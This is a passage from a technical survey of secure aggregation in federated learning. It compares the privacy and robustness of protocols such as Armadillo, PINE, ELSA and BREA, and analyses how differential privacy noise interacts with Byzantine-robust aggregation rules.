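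The sum could still wrap around, since the arithmetic is modulo a 253-bit prime. To rule this out, the worker takes 128 random combinations of the numbers, with the same multipliers of 0, 1 and −1 as in PINE, and proves that the results are small. For 16,384 numbers, this test may accept values about 450,000 times larger than intended, but they would have to be far larger than that to make the sum wrap around.

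The worker must also prove that its noise is small, because noise of 300 in the example above would add 3 to the total, and that each coordinate is within a limit. In the tests, every coordinate is a whole number from −6 to 6, so that even 5,000 updates can't overflow the range that the encryption allows for the total. Workers therefore have to round their updates to 13 levels.

### Rounds, uplink and running time

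A revision of the November 2025 paper, made in 2026, gives these measurements on an Apple M4 processor:

| Parameters | Upload per worker | Worker's computation | Server's computation per additional worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 832 | 166 kB | 1.1 s | 3 ms |
| 16,192 | 660 kB | 15 s | 15 ms |

An ordinary worker's communication and computation don't depend on the number of workers, but a helper downloads 224 bytes for each worker in the round. With 1,000 workers, a helper downloads 224 kB and spends 0.08 seconds on computation.

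The upload grows by 32 bytes per parameter because the masked numbers use the same large modulus as the proofs. For 1.2 million parameters, the upload would be about 38 MB, and the computation would take about 18 minutes if it kept growing in proportion to the number of parameters. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and tested none that large.

Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers with realistic network delays to time a complete aggregation. The server has to wait for slow workers in every round of communication, and the more rounds there are, the fewer workers it can lose in each, so it has to wait longer. If a protocol tolerates 10% dropouts, three rounds can each lose 3.3% of the workers, but nine rounds can each lose only 1.1%. Armadillo has three rounds and waits 12 seconds in each, and a complete aggregation takes 37 to 55 seconds. ACORN-robust, a single-server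 design from 2023, needs 9 to 13 rounds, waits 22.5 to 25.5 seconds in each, and takes at least 203 to 341 seconds in total. Its designers never implemented it, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computation by counting operations, but most of the difference comes from waiting.

### What Armadillo still has to trust

Ma and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, although it may collude with hostile workers. In the published steps, the helpers don't check the reports that lead to the final list, and the list has no minimum length. A dishonest server could therefore drop all workers but one, as S1 could in SecureFL. A minimum like ELSA's τ would limit this attack. Ma and colleagues also point out that a dishonest server could attach a false commitment to an honest worker's value, and the helper's report would then reveal the value. ELSA keeps updates private even if one server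 deviates from the protocol.

Armadillo also assumes that every worker has a registered public key. If the server's operator controls registration, it can enrol its own phones until they make up too many of the helpers. If its phones were 15% of all workers, it would control about 77 of the 512 helpers on average. Beyond 76, each additional helper gives the operator one equation about the 256 numbers in every worker's key. Preventing this requires someone independent of the operator to control registration, which brings back part of the problem of finding a second party. The helpers' decryption keys last for many rounds, so a helper that later colludes with the server can decrypt old messages that the server kept. Two colluding servers could do the same with old shares.

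### BREA and ByzSecAgg: the workers hold the shares

In BREA, the 2020 design in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, each worker sends every other worker a full-length share of its update, instead of a share of a short key. The workers use these shares to compute the distances that the server needs for Multi-Krum. The server thus learns every pairwise distance as well as the total of the selected updates, whereas Armadillo's server learns only which workers passed and their total. Each worker's upload grows in proportion to the number of workers n. With 100 workers, 1.2 million parameters and the 32-bit numbers of the 2020 tests, each worker would upload 480 MB of shares. Traffic for the distances grows with n³, or n² in an extended version. In the main test, 12 of 40 workers were hostile, and up to 7 could collude without learning anything, but any eight could reconstruct every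 update. By the paper's own condition, that setting tolerates only one dropout.

*ByzSecAgg* shortens the shares by cutting each update into K pieces and hiding them all in one polynomial. To get distances, workers share the pieces a second time in reverse order. For a difference with pieces a and b, (a + bt)(b + at) = ab + (a² + b²)t + abt², so the squared distance is the middle coefficient. Random numbers hide the other coefficients from the server, but it again learns all distances between whole updates. With 100 workers, of which 10 collude, 10 are hostile and 20 may drop out, K can be up to 20, and a worker uploads 10 numbers per parameter instead of BREA's 100. With 1,000 workers in the same proportions, the upload stays at 10 numbers per parameter if K is 200, but the server then receives about 399 million numbers for the distances, up from 391,000 with 100 workers. ByzSecAgg's commitments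 also require a large modulus, so its advantage over BREA, which was tested with 32-bit numbers, is much smaller in bytes. At 32 bytes per number, a worker would upload 384 MB for 1.2 million parameters.

BREA's commitments can reveal a worker's update. For each coordinate x, the worker publishes ψˣ modulo a large prime, where ψ is a public number. The privacy proof assumes that nobody can recover x from this value, which holds for large random exponents but not for rounded updates. With the rounding used in the tests, a coordinate between −1 and 1 has only 2,049 possible values, so an attacker can compute the commitment for each one and see which matches. Armadillo prevents this by including a fresh random number in each commitment. ByzSecAgg's commitments contain no such number, but each covers a whole piece of the update, which an attacker could realistically guess mainly when the piece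 is almost all zeros.

### One server against two

Running times can't settle the dispute. Armadillo was timed with 1,000 workers and at most 16,192 parameters, and most of that time was spent waiting for phones. ELSA was timed with at most 200 workers and at least 200,000 parameters, without that waiting. Ma and colleagues measured no two-server system, and ELSA's large lead is over RoFL, an older single-server design.

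The uplink is easier to compare because the formulas work for any model size. The table uses 10,000 parameters. The precision still differs: Armadillo's values have 13 levels, PINE's are multiples of 2⁻¹⁵ and ELSA's have 32 bits. PINE's figure is for an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

| | Armadillo, one server | PINE, two servers | ELSA, two servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | The server follows the protocol, and at most 75 of 512 helpers are hostile | Both servers follow the protocol and don't collude | One server for privacy, both for the norm bound |
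| Rounds for workers | One for ordinary workers, two more for helpers | One | One |
| Uplink per worker | About 460 kB | About 108 kB | About 5 MB, or 0.4 MB if the servers generate the numbers for converting bits |
| If workers drop out | The round continues without them if enough helpers answer | The round continues without them | The round continues if enough updates remain |
| If a server fails | The round stops | The round stops if either server fails | The round stops if either server fails |

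## The 2020 theorem on local differential privacy, and noise added under secret sharing

Hiding the updates from the servers doesn't limit what the published total reveals about those updates. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi claimed in 2020 that their protocol also provides local differential privacy, the strongest common form of protection, without the heavy noise it usually requires, but their theorem holds only under a weaker definition than the usual one. The main idea, adding noise under secret sharing so that the protocol reveals only a noisy total, is sound, and later systems apply it better.

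### What an exact total reveals

A membership attack on masked updates doesn't test whether a total over dozens of workers hides each worker, because a masked update is random by design and the server also sees the total. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports such an attack, with a precision of 61–70% on plain updates and about 50% on masked ones, which is no better than guessing. Some early experiments like this one seemed to support the assumption, made by many researchers, that the total hides each worker. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did study the total, using an information measure, but its bound contains terms that nobody can compute in practice.

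Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked the total directly. Their server holds two candidate updates for one worker and must decide which one went into the total. It treats the sum of the other workers' updates as noise and estimates the mean and spread of that noise from 25,000 simulated updates. Then it subtracts each candidate from the total and checks which remainder looks more like a sum of the other workers' updates.

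In the experiments, 60 to 90 workers trained a one-layer network for a single round. With the ADULT dataset and 210 parameters, the server's two error rates were both as low as 0.005 at the same time. With handwritten digits and 7,850 parameters, they were even lower. Raising the number of workers from 60 to 90 barely helped.

The attack works because small differences between candidates add up across coordinates. Suppose every coordinate of an update has size about 1. Two candidates then differ by at most 2 at any one coordinate, while the sum of 60 other updates typically varies by √60 ≈ 7.7, so a single coordinate barely distinguishes them. Over 210 coordinates, however, the candidates can be 2√210 ≈ 29 apart, which is 3.7 times the spread of the noise from the other updates. For d parameters and n other workers, Ngo and colleagues show that this ratio is at least 2√(d/n) in the worst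 case, or about 219 for 1.2 million parameters and 100 workers. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces doesn't help, because the leakage from the pieces adds up.

The test favours the attacker, who must already hold both candidate updates, and Ngo and colleagues chose the two that were easiest to tell apart among thousands of simulated ones. The attack therefore doesn't reconstruct an unknown update. But differential privacy has to hold against such an attacker, and the exact total falls far short, with δ above 0.1 on ADULT even at ε = 7. By 2026, some designers take this leakage for granted. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) uses secure aggregation to hide each institution's contribution and sets up a separate membership attack to measure what the published result reveals about donors.

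### Theorem III and its proof

He and colleagues start from ordinary private training, in which a trusted server adds noise ν to the average update in each round. They assume that ν is large enough to make the whole sequence of models (ε, δ)-differentially private. In their version, nobody needs to trust the server with the noise. Worker 1 adds n·ν to its update before splitting it into shares, and the other workers share their updates unchanged. The servers add up their shares as usual and obtain

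(x₁ + n·ν) + x₂ + … + xₙ.

Dividing by n gives the average plus ν, which is what the trusted server would have published. By Theorem III, this procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-local differential privacy for ε ≥ 1.

The proof goes through what each party sees:

1. A worker receives only the noisy total, which is differentially private by assumption.
2. S2 receives one share of each update, which reveals nothing by itself.
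3. S1 receives the other shares and S2's share of the total.

The written proof for S1 leaves a gap because it considers the shares separately from the total. The argument behind Theorem I fills this gap by showing that S1 learns nothing from its messages beyond the noisy total.

The condition ε ≥ 1 probably comes from a slip in the proof, which bounds the ratio of two probabilities by ε, where the standard definition uses e^ε. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the ratio can't be below 1 for every outcome, and a bound of ε therefore requires ε ≥ 1. With e^ε, the condition is unnecessary.

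### Why this isn't local differential privacy

The proof shows that what each party sees is private as long as the parties don't combine their views. But local differential privacy normally has to hold for everything a worker sends, which here means both shares together. In the background example, a worker shared the number 5 modulo 64 by sending 41 to S1 and 28 to S2. The two shares add up to 5 modulo 64 with probability 1 if the worker holds 5 and probability 0 if it holds 7. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ would have to be 1, which gives no protection.

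He and colleagues describe local differential privacy as requiring that no communication from a worker leak information about its data. Each share meets this requirement on its own, but the two shares together do not. Under Theorem III, only worker 1 has local differential privacy in the usual sense, because only its shares add up to a noisy update. If S1 and S2 collude, they can recover every other worker's exact update, whereas under standard local differential privacy they would see only noisy updates.

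The theorem therefore describes distributed differential privacy. *The Fundamental Price of Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Chen, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between local differential privacy, which allows for a malicious server, and distributed differential privacy, which assumes the server follows the protocol.

Letting a single worker supply all the noise causes further problems, even if the servers are honest:

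- **Worker 1 knows the noise.** Suppose three workers hold 3, 5 and 2, and worker 1 adds noise of 12. The published total is 22. Worker 1 subtracts 12 and its own 3 and learns that the other two hold 7 in total. It is in the same position as the server in the attack of Ngo and colleagues, with one fewer unknown. The proof overlooks this when it applies the guarantee to every worker.
- **Worker 1 can leave the noise out.** The servers see only random-looking shares, so they can't tell. The published total is then exact.
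- **Worker 1 can drop out.** The protocol continues without it, and the noise disappears with it.

### The noise of one worker in numbers

Theorem III covers only the plain sum (Algorithm 1), and He and colleagues accordingly describe their "non-robust protocol" as compatible with local differential privacy. The robust version can't simply adopt the method, because noise that is modest in the average of all updates is enormous relative to any one update.

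Suppose that 100 workers train a model with 1.2 million parameters, clip their updates to length 1, and want the average to carry noise with standard deviation 0.01 per coordinate. For worker 1's noise alone to provide this, it must have standard deviation 100 · 0.01 = 1 per coordinate. Its length is then about √1,200,000 ≈ 1,095, over a thousand times the length of any honest update.

A norm bound of 1 would reject worker 1's submission. Krum would never select it either, because its squared distance to every other update is about 1.2 million, compared with at most 4 between two honest updates. When the servers discard the submission, they also discard the noise, so they publish an exact total with no privacy protection and no warning that it is gone.

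In the usual arrangement for secure aggregation, as *Lotto* (2024) describes it, every worker adds an equal share of the noise. In the example, each of the 100 workers adds noise of 0.1 per coordinate. But the noise on each update still has a length of about 110, so a norm bound of 1 would reject every honest worker.

Raising the norm bound to 110 would let the honest updates through, but a hostile worker could then send a vector of length 110 in any direction. That would shift the average by 1.1, more than the length of the honest average. Krum would do no better. The squared distance between two honest updates is now about 24,000, give or take 31, which hides any real difference between them. If a hostile worker adds no noise, the squared distance from its update to each of the others is only about 12,000, so Krum would select it.

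Noise of 0.01 gives little protection. If an attacker knows the other 99 updates and has two opposite candidates for the last one, the two possible totals differ by 2, while the noise in the total is 1. By the formula of Ngo and colleagues, the attacker picks the right candidate 84% of the time. One round gives about ε = 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Reaching ε = 1 would take about 7.5 times as much noise.

The servers therefore have to check the updates before noise is added to them. Either the workers submit their noise separately, or the servers add noise after the check. The table compares the options in the example.

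| Who adds the noise | Noise per coordinate on one update | Length of that noise | Noise per coordinate on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 alone, as in Theorem III | 1 | 1,095 | 0.01 |
| All workers, in even shares on their updates | 0.1 | 110 | 0.01 |
| All workers, in separate submissions | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Each server, on its share of the total | 0 | 0 | 0.014 |

### Noise submitted apart from the update

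In the separate-submission design, a worker secret-shares its clipped update and its noise as two separate vectors. The servers run the robust rule on the updates alone, then add the noise shares to the total. The second vector doubles the upload, from 9.6 MB to 19.2 MB in the example with 64-bit shares and seeds.

The noise has to consist of whole numbers because the shares do. Chen and colleagues describe the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, which Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2021:

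1. Each worker clips and scales its update, then applies a random rotation so that no coordinate is much larger than the others.
2. It rounds each coordinate randomly to one of the two nearest integers, so that the result is right on average. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise.
3. It adds noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution on the integers, and reduces the result modulo M.
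4. The server adds everything up, reverses the rotation and scales the total back.

The Skellam mechanism replaces discrete Gaussian noise with the difference between two Poisson-distributed counts. This helps because a sum of Skellam variables is exactly Skellam, while a sum of discrete Gaussians is only approximately a discrete Gaussian.

Rounding also affects how much noise is needed. An update of length 1 spread evenly over 1.2 million coordinates has entries of about 0.0009. If the worker scales them by 100, each entry is 0.09 and rounds to 1 about 9% of the time and to 0 otherwise. The rounded vector has a length of about 331 instead of 100, so the workers would need more than three times the noise for the same privacy. With a scale of 32,768, rounding adds less than 0.02% to the length. The mechanism of Kairouz and colleagues also has each worker round again at random if the rounded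 vector is too long.

Submitting the noise separately protects the norm check, but the noise vector is unchecked, so a hostile worker can send a large vector of its choice as "noise". Even if the noise were limited to length 110, the worker could still shift the average by 1.1. The servers would need evidence that the worker drew its noise at random.

### When somebody omits or biases the noise

Omitted noise is the milder problem, because the other workers can add slightly more to compensate. Each worker adds noise of 0.112 per coordinate instead of 0.1, which allows for 20 of the 100 workers omitting their noise, sharing it with an accomplice or dropping out. If all 100 are honest, the total has 12% more noise than necessary.

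Biased noise is harder to prevent. One approach builds the noise from coin flips that no worker controls. The worker shares a bit b and proves, as in Prio, that it is 0 or 1. The servers then publish a random bit c. They use b if c is 0 and 1 − b if c is 1, which they can compute on their shares without communicating. The resulting bit is fair even if the worker always sends 0. Adding N such bits and subtracting N/2 gives noise with a standard deviation of √N/2.

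This is far too slow for training. At a scale of 32,768, noise of 0.1 becomes 3,277, which takes about 43 million bits per parameter. Servers can draw noise inside a secure computation more efficiently. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) cites *Secure Noise Sampling for DP in MPC with Finite Precision* and a benchmark of such protocols. Whichever method the servers use, they have to run it for every worker and every parameter, whereas noise from the servers themselves is needed only once per parameter.

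### Noise from each server

To protect the total in Algorithm 1, S2 can add noise to its share before sending it to S1, so that S1 sees only a noisy total. S1 adds its own noise before publishing the result, because S2 could otherwise subtract the noise it added and obtain the exact total.

Each server must add the full amount of noise, because each can subtract its own noise from the published result, leaving only the other's. In the example, both add noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate to the total. Outsiders can't subtract either server's noise, so they see a combined standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41. In the average, that is 0.014 per coordinate instead of 0.01. If each server added only 0.71, the published total would have noise of 1, but each server could reduce it to 0.71 and learn more than the guarantee allows.

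The factor of √2 is a small drawback. The workers add no noise, so they can't omit or bias it, and dropouts don't reduce it. The robust rule runs on exact updates, and the upload doesn't grow. The noise on the average is about seven times smaller than under standard local differential privacy.

If S1 leaves out its noise, S2 can compute the exact total, but S2's noise alone still hides it from everyone else, including S1. So one honest server protects the workers from the other server and the public, as long as the servers don't collude.

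A server that biases its noise can do more damage, because it can add any vector and so choose how the model changes. In ELSA, a malicious server can already alter the total, so the noise adds no new risk. AlphaFL's tags would reveal a change to a value after S1 has shared it, but not that S1 chose the value instead of drawing it at random.

The two servers could draw the noise together by combining one secret bit from each. Each combined bit is a fair coin flip if either server is honest, and neither server knows its value. This would also remove the factor of √2, since neither server could subtract any of the noise. But with simple coin flips, noise with a standard deviation of 32,768 on the scaled total needs about 4.3 billion secure multiplications per parameter. AlphaFL with noise would therefore need one of the more efficient samplers.

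### How many bits each worker has to send

Differential privacy can reduce communication because the added noise hides fine detail in the updates, so workers don't need to send it. Chen and colleagues studied this in 2022 for secure aggregation with n workers, d parameters and a privacy budget of ε per round. They show that min(n²ε², d) bits per worker, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to come within a constant factor of the accuracy of central differential privacy.

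Their method multiplies each update by a public random matrix with m rows, where m is about n²ε². The workers add discrete Gaussian noise to these short vectors and secret-share them, and the server converts the total back to d coordinates. The conversion adds a squared error of at most 2d/m for updates of length 1. The noise alone causes a squared error on the order of d/(n²ε²), so with this choice of m the compression doesn't change the order of the total error.

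In the example with 100 workers and 1.2 million parameters, ε = 1 gives n²ε² = 10,000. Each worker would send 10,000 numbers instead of 1.2 million, or 80 kB instead of 9.6 MB at 64 bits each. The compression adds a squared error of at most 240 to the average, compared with about 6,700 from the noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 10, n²ε² is a million, close to d, so the method saves little communication.

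Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better under secure aggregation. The server sees only the total, which is no longer than one worker's message, so if each worker sends b bits, the server learns only b bits, however many workers there are. The bound of min(n²ε², d) applies to methods that are right on average. Without that condition, a server that always answers zero would look good, because its squared error is at most 1, compared with 120 for the noise of 0.01 in the example. But it would never train the model.

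In the experiments, a next-word model with about 4 million parameters and 1,000 workers per round reached 21.2% accuracy with 10 bits per parameter (a 5 MB upload) and 20.7% with 1.2 bits (0.6 MB). The noise was half the clipping length, which gives weak privacy protection. The next-word model used 12-bit numbers. A two-server system that checks norms as PINE does needs 64 bits per number, which would raise the 0.6 MB to 3.2 MB. An image model with about a million parameters needed 0.24 bits per parameter, or 30 kB.

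Hiding the inputs increases communication even without noise. *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* (Chen, Özgür and colleagues, 2022) considers n workers who each hold one item from a list of d items. A worker can send its item in log d bits without security, but needs on the order of n log d bits with secure aggregation. For 1,000 workers and a million items, that is about 20 bits against 2.5 kB, though sharing the full table of counts would take 1.25 MB.

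With two servers, workers can get around the limit on the total's length. In *PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), each worker sends only a few randomly chosen blocks of its update, scaled up to compensate. If the update is (2, 3, 1, 4) and the blocks have two entries, the worker sends either (4, 6, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 2, 8), which average to the true update. It sends this vector as two short keys, one for each server, which the servers expand into shares of it. Neither key reveals which blocks the worker chose. The worker also proves that its vector has few non-zero blocks and, using PINE, that it isn't too long.

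Keeping the choice of blocks secret limits the extra noise. Scaling up a block increases a worker's influence on it, so if everyone knew the blocks, sending 1 number in 64 would require 64 times the noise. But an observer who doesn't know whether a worker contributed to a block learns less from the total. For updates with 8 million parameters from 100,000 workers, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Asi and colleagues calculate that the upload falls from 64 MB to about 1 MB, while the noise grows by about 10%.

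By the 2022 lower bound, secure aggregation would need at least about 3 MB per worker for the same accuracy. PREAMBLE can go below that because the total that the servers compute is much longer than any message a worker sends, so the argument about b bits doesn't apply. PREAMBLE still relies on the servers not colluding, because if they combine their keys, they see which blocks a worker sent and what was in them.

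### What noise on the output leaves uncovered

Differential privacy covers only the outputs that carry noise. In Algorithm 2, S2 receives the exact distance between every pair of updates. In the earlier example, worker 1 sent (1, 1) and worker 3 sent (0.9, 1.3), so S2 received a squared distance of 0.10. If worker 3 had sent (1, 1.2), S2 would have received 0.04. S2 can distinguish the two cases with certainty, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss to S2, however much noise the servers add to the total afterwards.

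Revealing which workers a rule selected also leaks information, because the selection changes from round to round. Suppose each of three workers has a property that contributes the same amount to its updates every round, and the server knows which workers each total includes. If the total is 8 for workers 1 and 2, 7 for workers 2 and 3, and 9 for workers 1 and 3, the server can work out that the individual values are 5, 3 and 4. If all three had taken part every round, the server would know only that the values add up to 12. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) carries out attacks of this kind, in which the server follows the protocol and sees only the totals over many rounds.

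A federation of pharmaceutical companies relies on the same fact for protection. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), a participant could find out that someone had trained on a given compound, but not who, as long as every company takes part in every round. A rule like Multi-Krum, which drops different workers in different rounds, would break that condition if anyone learned the selection. Adding noise to each total would make the equations inexact but wouldn't hide the selection, which depends on the private updates.

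Robust rules also change how much noise the output needs. Replacing one of 101 updates of length 1 moves a plain average by at most 2/101, or about 0.02. With Krum, the same replacement can move the result by 2. Suppose that 51 workers send the vector u and 50 send −u. Krum picks u, because its senders have more close neighbours. If one worker switches from u to −u, Krum picks −u. Krum therefore needs about 100 times as much noise as the average, or about 1 per coordinate instead of 0.01.

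SecureFL hides the distances and weights, which removes the leak to the servers but not this sensitivity. It still reveals the exact total of the trust scores to S1, and AlphaFL reveals the exact number of accepted updates. A formal guarantee would have to cover those numbers too, for example through added noise.

A fixed norm bound avoids these problems. Honest workers clip their updates to the bound, so they pass the check whatever their data are, and the list of accepted workers reveals nothing about those data. The sensitivity is the same as for a plain sum. PINE's small chance of rejecting an honest update can be included in δ. PINE's check followed by noise from each server therefore gives a complete differential privacy guarantee against either server alone, as long as both follow the protocol.

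## Noise added by each worker: what local differential privacy costs robust training

PINE's norm check, followed by noise from each server, protects workers' privacy only as long as the servers keep their shares to themselves. Local differential privacy (LDP) removes that condition because each worker adds noise to its update before splitting it. This makes the average much noisier and hostile workers' updates harder to detect.

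### The √n cost

In the background section, noise of σ = 19.4C per coordinate gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for updates clipped to length C. If a trusted server adds this noise once to the sum of n updates, their average has noise of σ/n. Under local differential privacy (LDP), every worker adds the noise, and the average has noise of σ/√n because the variances of independent noise add up. With 100 workers, the noise per coordinate is 1.94C under LDP and 0.194C with a trusted server. LDP would need 10,000 workers to match a trusted server with 100.

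The length of the noise vector also grows with √d. The table gives the number of workers at which the noise in one round's average has length C, the maximum length of an average of clipped updates. The two-server column assumes that each server adds noise of σ to the total, as in the previous section.

| Parameters | Trusted server | Two servers | LDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 160 | 230 | 26,000 |
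| 10,000 | 1,900 | 2,700 | 3.8 million |
| 1.2 million | 21,000 | 30,000 | 450 million |

Training can make progress with more noise than this because noise partly cancels over many rounds, but each round uses some of the privacy budget.

A better protocol can't remove this gap. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) cites proofs that the best possible squared error is of order d/(nε²) under LDP and d/(n²ε²) with a trusted server. Extra rounds of messages don't help if the server sees all of them, according to earlier work cited in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (2026).

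The table assumes that the guarantee covers everything a worker holds. A guarantee for single records needs much less noise. If a worker clips each record's gradient to length C and averages b of them, replacing one record changes the average by at most 2C/b, so the worker needs only 1/b of the noise. With batches of 1,000 records, a model with 1.2 million parameters needs 450 workers instead of 450 million.

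### How noise gives hostile workers cover

In the previous section's example, Krum selected a hostile update that had no noise added, because its squared distance to each honest update was only about 12,000, half the squared distance between two honest updates. The hostile worker can also shift its update by 100 in any direction, which raises the squared distance to about 22,000, and Krum will still select it. Honest updates have a length of at most 1 before noise is added.

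Privacy noise also lets an attacker shift a single coordinate further without standing out. Suppose the honest values for one parameter average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An attack called A Little Is Enough sends the average minus 1.5 standard deviations, which is −0.02. About 7% of honest values are even lower, so a rule that discards −0.02 will discard honest workers too. Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the overall standard deviation to 0.102, and the attack then sends −0.143. This value is just as hard to tell from an honest one, but it is five times as far from the honest average.

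*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) relates how far an attacker can deviate without detection to the amount of noise from honest workers along the direction of the attack. Independent Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the attacker can choose any direction.

### The batch size that Krum and its relatives need

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, calculated how privacy noise affects the guarantees of existing robust rules. Those guarantees hold if the standard deviation of the honest updates, divided by the length of the true gradient, stays below a constant k that depends on the rule. With n workers, f of them hostile, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, and its k is (n − f)/(√8 · f). With 5 hostile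 workers among 11, k is 0.42.

Their guarantee covers single records in a single training step, so the noise shrinks as the batch grows. For a model with 69 parameters, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise alone gives a ratio of at least 3.5 with batches of 50 records, far above 0.42. With batches of 500, the ratio can be as low as 0.35.

If the share of hostile workers is fixed, the batch has to grow with √d for MDA and with √(nd) for Krum and the median. Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, needs a batch of more than 5,000 records per worker, but that figure leaves out the constants. By the formula in their proof, MDA with 10% hostile workers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs at least 31,000 records per worker.

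The 69-parameter model is a logistic regression that detects phishing websites. At a batch size of 50, it trained well when the workers added noise or when 5 of the 11 workers were hostile, but did visibly worse with both. At a batch size of 500, the combination did no harm. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) reports a similar pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Batch size and the choice of robust rule mattered a lot when the workers added noise, but hardly at all without it.

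The condition on the ratio is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a rule can work even when the condition fails. Guerraoui and colleagues describe an antagonism between privacy and robustness that may be hard to resolve in practice, but they do not claim a strict impossibility.

### Privacy, robustness and accuracy in one bound

Two years later, much the same group replaced that condition with a bound on the training error itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, consider n workers with m records each, f of them hostile. Each honest worker protects its single records from the server and from all other workers. G measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is then at least of order

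d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

The first term is the error from privacy alone and contains the √n penalty of LDP. The last term is the error that attackers can cause even without privacy, since a hostile worker can pass for an honest one with unusual data. The middle term appears only when a system needs both privacy and robustness to attackers.

The proof of the middle term uses a private and robust algorithm to estimate the average of one worker's data. Suppose that f workers hold only the value −1, n − f − 1 workers hold only +1, and one worker holds private records with an unknown average. Any f workers could be hostile, so the algorithm's answer has to be accurate for every possible group of n − f workers. Allouah and colleagues show that if the algorithm has error ϱ, its answer can be used to estimate the unknown average with a squared error of about ϱ · (n − f)/(f + 1).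 But the worker's noise prevents anyone from estimating that average with a squared error much below 1/(ε²m²), so ϱ can't be much smaller than (f + 1)/((n − f)ε²m²).

The middle term is only f/d times the first, so with 10 hostile workers and 10,000 parameters it is a thousandth of the first. However, it stays this small only if the rule handles high-dimensional noise well. Suppose there are 100 workers, 10 of them hostile, and every update has noise of σ per coordinate. The total variance of an honest update is 10,000σ², and the median's squared error is bounded only by about f/n of that, or 1,000σ². But because the noise is spread over all directions, the 90 honest updates have a variance of only about 100σ² in any single direction. A rule that evaluates updates by their spread in the worst single direction limits the attackers' effect to about 10σ², compared with the roughly 100σ² that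 the honest workers' noise alone adds to the squared error of the average.

The 2023 paper's rule, SMEA, does this by trying every set of n − f updates and averaging the one whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. With 10 hostile workers among 100, there are about 17 trillion sets, so the rule is practical only for a handful of workers. The matching upper bound on the error assumes this rule and a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. The losses of deep networks aren't strongly convex. The lower bound is proved only for very small ε, below about 0.007 for 100 workers with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove this limit but give a slightly looser bound.

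In their experiments, 7 workers, 3 of them hostile, trained the phishing detector with batches of only 25 records. Over the whole training run, with δ = 10⁻⁴, the results under four attacks were:

| ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.14 | about 80% |
| 0.32 | about 80% |
| 0.19 | about 75%, a little lower under one attack |

This result combines strong privacy with nearly half the workers hostile, without the batch of 500 used in the 2021 tests. However, the model has only 69 parameters, and the privacy guarantee covers single records.

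Noise can also give limited protection against attackers. Zhang and Hu (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Variance Reduction and Differential Privacy*, compared plain averaging with and without noise on Fashion-MNIST. The noisy version did better when 10–25% of workers were hostile, and both versions failed above 25%. Bulyan, a robust rule related to Krum, did clearly better than either.

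Zhang and Hu then reduced the noise's effect by having workers average their gradients over several steps and send only the largest entries. With 20% hostile workers and ε = 1.01 for a worker's whole dataset, they report accuracy gains of up to 67.34%. Their system uses secure aggregation to hide individual updates and assumes that hostile workers add their noise honestly, so the result isn't evidence about LDP.

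### Why a few dishonest workers do more harm as privacy tightens

In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) use the simplest LDP protocol, randomised response, to explain a further weakness. Each worker holds 1 or −1. It reports its true value with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the opposite value otherwise, which gives roughly 2ε-LDP. The average report is ε times the true average, so the server divides by ε to correct it, which also magnifies hostile reports.

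Suppose that 100 of 10,000 workers are hostile and report 1 where they would otherwise have reported −1:

| ε | Honest workers reporting their true value | What one report counts for | Typical error without attack | Shift caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | ±2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 55% | ±10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | ±100 | 1 | 2 |

If the hostile workers lied about their data but otherwise followed the protocol, they would shift the average by 0.02 in every row. At ε = 0.01, 1% of the workers can move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

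Cheu and colleagues prove that in any LDP protocol where each worker sends its message without further interaction, m hostile workers out of n can add error at least of order m/(εn), so a hostile share of order ε is enough to make the result useless. For some tasks, the added error also grows with the dimension of the data. When the server estimates how often people type each of d words, the added error is about √d/ε times what hostile workers could cause by lying about their data.

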